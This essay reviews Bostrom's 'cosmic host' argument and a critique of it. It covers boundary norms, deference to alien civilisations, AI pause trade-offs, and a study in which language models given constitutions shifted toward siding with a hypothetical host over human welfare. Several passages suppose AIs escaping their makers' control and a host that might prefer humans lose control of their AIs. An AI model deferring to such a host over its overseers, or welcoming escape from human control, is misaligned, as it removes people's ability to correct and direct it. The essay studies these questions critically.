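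His main candidates for such norms concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. A norm of getting consent before entering someone's home seems deeper than a norm of copying this season's fashions. On a cosmic scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting the Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He thinks that moral philosophers have long looked for norms like these, and that the results mostly support ordinary values such as honesty, nonviolence and charity.

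The reviewer thought it plausible but far from clear that boundaries play this role, and noted that little mathematics supported the idea. Human moral philosophy reflects human circumstances, while cosmic norms might reflect circumstances we know nothing about. For all we know, most civilisations have a norm against something that seems harmless to us, such as logarithmic spirals. Other civilisations might also consider humans too primitive for the norms to protect, or already regard us as defectors because of how we treat animals.

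### Reasons to comply

Bostrom thinks we would have a prudential reason to follow cosmic norms, because what happens to us or to the things we care about may depend on whether we do. He also describes three possible moral reasons, which he calls constitutive, derivative and epistemic. Each would help a morally uncertain civilisation in a different way.

On the constitutive account, cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, are part of what makes moral claims true. Someone who is unsure whether to create as many happy lives as possible is then partly unsure what the host's norms are, which is a matter of fact. Moral questions would have definite answers, though these would be hard to discover. But the host might have cruel norms. We could exclude those by idealising, but we would need a standard for deciding which changes count as improvements, and our uncertainty about values would make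 us uncertain about that standard too.

The derivative account doesn't require the host to be right about anything. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked for the window to stay open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you could close it. A new immigrant may have a reason to obey a law that seems mildly harmful, even when nobody would notice a violation. A civilisation could similarly defer to the host without first settling what is valuable. This kind of reason can support following a minor request, but not hurting somebody because the host wants it.

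On the epistemic account, there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, and the host is better at finding them. Its members are far ahead of us in almost every other area of knowledge, so it would be odd if our one species, with its troubled history, had better moral judgement. This is a reason to be less confident in our own views, but it doesn't tell us what to believe instead, since we have no way to ask the host. Bostrom suggests imagining how a question would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings who evolved differently. We could also leave resources unspent until we hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding.

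Waiting would lose very little, but our successors must still be willing to follow the norms once they learn them. A civilisation that doesn't know how powerful it is has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak. If it later discovers that it is one of the strongest, that reason disappears. So the host might care more about whether we become the sort of civilisation that respects norms than about what we do with our resources today.

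### Why hard maximising may be a mistake

Bostrom thinks it may be wrong to treat cosmic norms as just one more constraint on getting as much as possible. He wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates, respects others' preferences and doesn't push too hard for its own. The norms might allow it to use some of its resources for its own purposes and to have some say in what the norms become. The host might give one vote to each person, to each civilisation or to each joule of energy, or might give more votes to older civilisations. A newcomer shouldn't decide its own share by insisting on the voting rule it likes best.

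He adds that others may judge how we reach a decision as well as the decision itself, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". For example, a guest who calculates how much she can eat and still be invited back isn't a good guest, even if she stays within that limit. But his own account of how the host influences distant places relies on agents who predict one another and respond to incentives, so it would be hard to do without game theory entirely. His point seems more convincing as a warning against treating every relationship as a contest.

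Bostrom's other argument is that human values are quite resource-satiable, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Ben would share this preference, while Ana would be indifferent, since both options give her one galaxy on average.

If 100 civilisations like Ben share 1,000 galaxies equally, each has 99% of what it hopes for. But if they all have linear values like Ana's and want different things, each has only 1% of what it could have had from all 1,000. A group can therefore admit a newcomer like Ben at very little loss to anyone. Modest wants may weaken a party when it bargains over a fixed number of galaxies, but they also make it easier to include.

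Bostrom thinks that a new AI's cooperativeness probably matters more to the host than its goals. How cooperative the AI is may depend on its decision theory and on how easily it is satisfied. If AIs that escape human control usually have insatiable goals that compete with one another, the host has a reason to hope that we succeed in aligning AI with human values. A satiable goal might be technically easier to build into an AI than everything humans want.

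### Building superintelligence, and waiting

Humans know little about cosmic norms, seldom try to follow them, and have hardly any power beyond one planet's surface. A superintelligence would be better on all three counts, so Bostrom infers that the cosmic host may want us to build one. An extremely cooperative superintelligence would switch itself off if it concluded that the host would rather it didn't exist, which limits the harm it could do by the host's standards. One that was only fairly cooperative could still be a useful trading partner, but a quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than none at all.

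He thinks that the passage of time itself probably matters little to the host, although about 60 million people die each year. It matters more that delay could prevent us from ever building superintelligence, because we might die out or become permanently stuck first. For example, AI that can detect dissent could make it possible to enforce one ideology for ever.

If a developer a year ahead of its rivals pauses for six months to check its safety mechanisms, the pause tends to end by itself because the rivals catch up. A six-month pause is more likely to become permanent if campaigners persuade world leaders to ban anyone from running advanced models, since public opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain power.

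This resembles the argument about astronomical waste, where a small change in the probability of success outweighs a long delay. But a pause can also change what kind of superintelligence we build. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we ever build one and, if we do, an even chance that it will be a good citizen. A pause that lowers the chance of building one to 88% is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good citizen above about 51.1%, assuming that a bad citizen has no positive value to the host. If a bad citizen does active harm, a smaller increase is enough. Bostrom finds it very unclear whether later development would produce an AI that the host likes better. He therefore concludes only that the host would probably dislike delays that greatly increase the risk of never building superintelligence, other things being equal.

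### A ladder of assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a summary of a longer critique, describes Bostrom's argument as a ladder of assumptions, each of which depends on the ones below it:

1. It makes sense to think of superintelligences and aliens as rational.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a huge scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
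4. Some of those preferences are binding on us, or it is prudent for us to follow them.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. Suppose Ana's civilisation gives a tenth of its galaxies to whatever it thinks the host wants, and gets something back only if all five are true. Because its values are linear, it must then get back about six times what it gave to break even on average. Losing a tenth of 1,000 galaxies would matter little to Ben's civilisation, so it could reasonably comply on much weaker evidence.

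The critique first argues that intelligence needn't lead to technology or reasoning like ours. Octopuses, for example, are clever and dexterous but don't build radio telescopes. Advanced civilisations may also have no interest in what others do. They might merge into their surroundings, hide because contact tends to end in war, or sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently. If the host is only a small minority of advanced civilisations, others have less reason to be bound by its preferences.

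The critique also distinguishes norms that last because many parties expect one another to comply from rules that hold only because a stronger party can easily impose them. We might have a strong prudential reason to obey imposed rules, but little moral reason. Unequal power may also make Critch's boundaries less secure. People respect one another's boundaries partly because others can resist or retaliate, and humans could do neither against a civilisation that controls a million galaxies.

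Deference could also give up things that humans are right to value. The critique proposes a minimal set of norms that many rational agents might share:

- keep one's beliefs accurate
- give weight to everyone who matters morally
- put preventing extreme suffering first
- cooperate with agents whose choices correlate with one's own
- avoid irreversible mistakes

A civilisation could do all of this and still have no friendship, play, discovery or art. Bostrom's paper also raises the more worrying possibility that the host may prefer that we lose control of our AIs. This could happen if AIs that escape their makers' control nearly always share one goal and make up most of the host. A civilisation that deferred completely to the host would then have to approve of losing control of its own AIs, even though that would be its worst failure.

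There may also be no host yet. In that case we can't defer to anyone, and any norms we spread might be the first. We could allow for all these doubts by giving cosmic norms a small weight in a moral parliament, and increasing it as we find more evidence that they exist and learn what they require.

### What language models do when told about the host

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), a companion study to the critique, tests whether current AI systems can be persuaded to follow a hypothetical host. It starts with a 37-clause constitution (a document of principles for an AI) based on one that the AI company Anthropic had published. Language models playing six delegates proposed amendments to each clause. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a member of the Buddhist-influenced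 Kyoto School and a representative of the host. Another model combined their amendments into two constitutions, one assuming a 10% credence in the host and the other 90%.

The study then gave models 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they chose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first and one that followed the host. Most models answered the full set three times, with and without a constitution in their instructions.

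Google's Gemini 3 Pro sided with the host in 18% of cases without a constitution and in 35% with the 90% version. With the 10% version, its share fell by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from human welfare by 18 points under the 90% version, but most of that shift went to reducing suffering and only 4 points to the host. Its successor, Opus 4.6, moved towards the host by 3 points, or about three answers out of 90. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less likely to side with the host.

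A constitution with no mention of aliens or simulations, only an instruction to reason about policies for many similar agents, moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards the host, more than the 90% version did. On a separate set of problems like Newcomb's, the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards evidential decision theory, compared with 12 for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. The study interprets this as evidence that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not only to the cosmic content. This is plausible, but the policy-only constitution also left out a strict rule that put preventing severe suffering first. In one dilemma, that rule made several models stop siding with the host, so its absence may partly explain the larger shift.

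These are small experiments in which language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, and the models may have been imitating science fiction instead of reasoning. The experiments can't show whether a superintelligence would discover cosmic norms. They are slight evidence against the idea that advanced minds will converge by default, since the models learned from much of the same human writing but responded to the same document in quite different ways, apparently because of how each company had trained them.

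### Would a wise maximiser behave any differently?

A civilisation that cares only about its own aims still has reason to cooperate if others can predict its behaviour and prefer cooperative partners. Whether it maximises its position or follows shared norms, it should survive, keep its promises, avoid needless conflict and learn more before it does anything irreversible.

How closely the two policies agree depends on how others respond. Suppose a civilisation divides 100 galaxies with each of many partners, and the norm is an equal split. A maximiser could demand 60. If a fraction *f* of its partners refuse unfair demands and the rest give in, it can expect 60 × (1 − *f*) galaxies from each deal, compared with 50 if it follows the norm. It does better by following the norm if more than a sixth of its partners would refuse. Critch's idea of refusing to trade with those who behave badly therefore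 matters a lot, because a fairly small number of civilisations that enforce a norm can make everyone else follow it. If nobody enforces it, maximisers gain at the expense of those who follow it.

The two policies also differ when civilisations can't predict each other well. A maximiser cooperates only if its own choice is good enough evidence that the other side will cooperate too. A good citizen may cooperate on weaker evidence, like an immigrant who obeys the law when nobody is watching. This makes it a more reliable partner, though it will sometimes help strangers who never help it.

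A maximiser and a good citizen differ most in how they treat the weak. Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a powerful civilisation spares weaker ones partly because stronger civilisations may exist and reason as it does. A maximiser that became certain it was the strongest would lose this reason unless it was updateless, while a good citizen would still have a moral reason. Such certainty is hard to reach, but a civilisation that expects to learn more over billions of years can't rely on never reaching it.

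Finally, the norms might require something terrible, such as letting simulated people suffer. A civilisation that deferred without limit would comply, while a maximiser that cared about those people would refuse unless it expected to prevent even more suffering in return. A civilisation could limit its deference to the host, but it would have to use its own values to set the limit, so it would need to resolve at least some of the moral uncertainty that made deference attractive.
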